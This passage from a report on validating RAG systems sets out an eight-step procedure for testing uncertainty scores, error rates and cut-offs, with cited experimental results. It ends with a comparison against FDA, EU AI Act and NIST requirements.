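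Adjusting the cut-off during use does not necessarily help. Kotte set cut-offs on one dataset and applied them to another in 16 tests with a 10% error target. Fixed cut-offs and cut-offs that adapted to recent errors both missed the target in 14 tests. The tests were severe, because the models were wrong on at least 40% of the new material. A third method met the target in all 16 tests by answering only when its record of past errors justified it, but it needed the correct result for every question, including those it had declined to answer. Kotte also proved that no method can guarantee a target under arbitrary changes in the data if it answers some questions and learns only whether those answers were right.

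### A validation procedure

The procedure proposed below combines these findings with those on silent errors and labelling. Nobody has tested it from start to finish, and the table shows which parts experiments support and which rest on judgement.

| Step | Supported by evidence | Matter of judgement |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Define the error | The definition can reverse a score's apparent quality | Which errors matter, and what rate is tolerable |
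| 2. Remove, thin and replace passages | Scores behave differently when evidence is missing or misleading | How closely planned failures must resemble real ones |
| 3. Report results by retrieval state | Averages hide large differences between groups | How many groups to separate |
| 4. Count silent errors | They limit how low any cut-off can push the error rate | – |
| 5. Have experts label answers | Automatic labels can favour or penalise a score | How many experts to use |
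| 6. Set the cut-off on local data | Cut-offs and trained scores often fail on new material | How large a safety margin to keep |
| 7. Run alongside staff without acting on the output | – | The whole step |
| 8. Retest after any change | Changes in retrieval or data shift scores and error rates | How often to retest when nothing has visibly changed |

The operator should define an error according to the system's purpose and count refusals separately. Before seeing any results, the operator should also write down the highest tolerable error rate and the lowest useful coverage, because it is tempting to relax a target that the system has just missed.

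In the second step, the operator collects questions with known answers and known supporting passages, using the documents the system will actually search. The operator then asks the system each question in several versions: with all the necessary passages, with one necessary passage removed, with nothing useful, with related passages about the wrong thing, and with a passage that contains a false fact. The operator should also ask each question without any passages, but otherwise keep the prompt and the number of passages the same. Planned removals may be neater than real failures, so the test should also include failed searches from the system's logs.

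Each retrieval state needs its own coverage, error rate among accepted answers and AUROC, with confidence intervals. *RAGScope* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) shows the need for separate results. It uses word overlap between answers and their source text to estimate which answers were unsupported. When the safest-looking half of all answers was accepted, 14.1% were unsupported. When the same rule was applied to each task separately, the figure was 6.7% for answers to questions and 53.6% for descriptions generated from data.

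Reporting results separately for each retrieval state requires more accepted answers. Showing an error rate below 5% in each of four states takes at least 236 accepted answers without an error, or 59 per state. If the system declines almost every question when evidence is missing, it may never produce 59 accepted answers in that state. The operator can then instead report how many wrong answers the system accepts per 100 questions asked.

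It also helps to test each kind of output separately. Mason and Anand found that small models had lower entropy when they invented citations than when they gave real ones, so low entropy was not a sign of a correct citation. A law office that tested only factual answers would miss this. A local check should also establish whether higher stated confidence goes with correct answers, since its AUROC was 0.28–0.36 in Mason and Anand's tests but 0.89 in Julka's clinical stress test.

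Silent errors are wrong answers with zero disagreement between samples, so a disagreement alarm always misses them. For each retrieval state, the operator records the share of wrong answers that are silent and the share of zero-disagreement answers that are wrong. The second figure is the error rate that remains at the strictest possible cut-off. If it is too high, more samples may not help, and the operator will need a different signal, such as a check on whether the retrieved passages contain enough information to answer the question.

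Two experts should label each answer independently, without seeing its score, and a third can settle disagreements. They need sources beyond the retrieved passages so they can judge whether an answer is true, as well as whether the passages support it. An expert who saw only the faulty profile of Edith Valler would mark "Marlin" as correct. An AI judge can label a larger sample once the operator has compared its labels with the experts' labels, but labelling mistakes limit what any test can show. If 1% of labels are wrong, a sample of 299 answers will contain about three wrong labels, too many to support a claim of less than 1% error.

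The operator then uses part of the labelled data to set the cut-off and keeps the rest for a final test. Answers based on the same document should stay in the same part, as Liu, Chen and colleagues required in their evaluation, or the test will be easier than real use. Their results also show the risk of borrowing settings from other sources. A classifier trained on text features had an AUROC of 0.879 when its training and test examples came from the same six sources. When they held out each source in turn, its average fell to 0.466, worse than guessing and well below the 0.644 of a simple word-overlap score that needed no training. Training on 50 labelled examples from the new source raised the average to 0.665, and 200 raised it to 0.685, still well below the original 0.879.

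In the seventh step, the system answers and scores real questions while staff work as before, without seeing its output. This trial shows what mix of questions the system receives, how often searches fail and how many answers staff would have to review. Experts should label a random sample of both accepted and declined answers, since Kotte's proof shows how little an operator can guarantee from accepted answers alone. *Medical world models in healthcare* (2026), a review of a different kind of medical AI, recommends validating systems at institutions that did not help develop them, and again at later dates, because patients and practices change. No experiment described here measured how much such a trial improves the safety of a RAG system.

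Any change to the model version, prompt, temperature, search index, passage length or set of documents should trigger a retest. In the clinical test by Ziletti and D'Ambrosi, an instability cut-off of 0.1 would have flagged a typical wrong answer from GPT-OSS before the researchers added retrieval, but accepted one afterwards. Providers can also update hosted models without the customer changing anything, so it makes sense to run a fixed set of test questions on a schedule.

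### What regulators ask for

US medical-device guidance, the EU AI Act and the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) framework call for testing and monitoring, but none sets a maximum error rate for RAG answers or prescribes an uncertainty score.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates an AI product only if it counts as a medical device. Some software that helps clinicians make decisions and lets them review the basis for its advice does not. In its January 2025 draft guidance on AI-enabled devices, the FDA recommends testing on data that represent the intended patients and conditions, reporting results for subgroups and planning how to monitor performance after release. Under its December 2024 final guidance on planned changes, a manufacturer can describe future modifications in advance, along with the tests each must pass. This resembles the eighth step,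 but it covers retrieval changes only if the manufacturer includes them in the plan.

The EU AI Act places its main testing duties on providers of high-risk systems. Before release, they must test a system against metrics and probabilistic thresholds they defined beforehand. They must also state its accuracy in the instructions for use, design it so that people can oversee it, and monitor it after release. Many AI medical devices are high-risk, as are tools that help courts research and interpret the law, but a law firm's own research assistant usually is not. The European Commission proposed in November 2025 to postpone the high-risk duties, so providers need to confirm which dates apply to their products.

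NIST's voluntary AI Risk Management Framework (2023) asks organisations to demonstrate that a system is valid and reliable, document how far the results apply beyond the conditions in which it was developed, and monitor it in use. Its 2024 supplement on generative AI covers confident false output and advises organisations to verify sources and citations before and after release, and not to infer general performance from narrow or anecdotal tests.

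The first, seventh and eighth steps therefore have clear counterparts in at least one of these documents. The second and fourth steps are more specific than anything the three documents require. A developer could define metrics in advance, test on representative questions and monitor the product after release without removing a necessary passage to see whether the uncertainty score rises.
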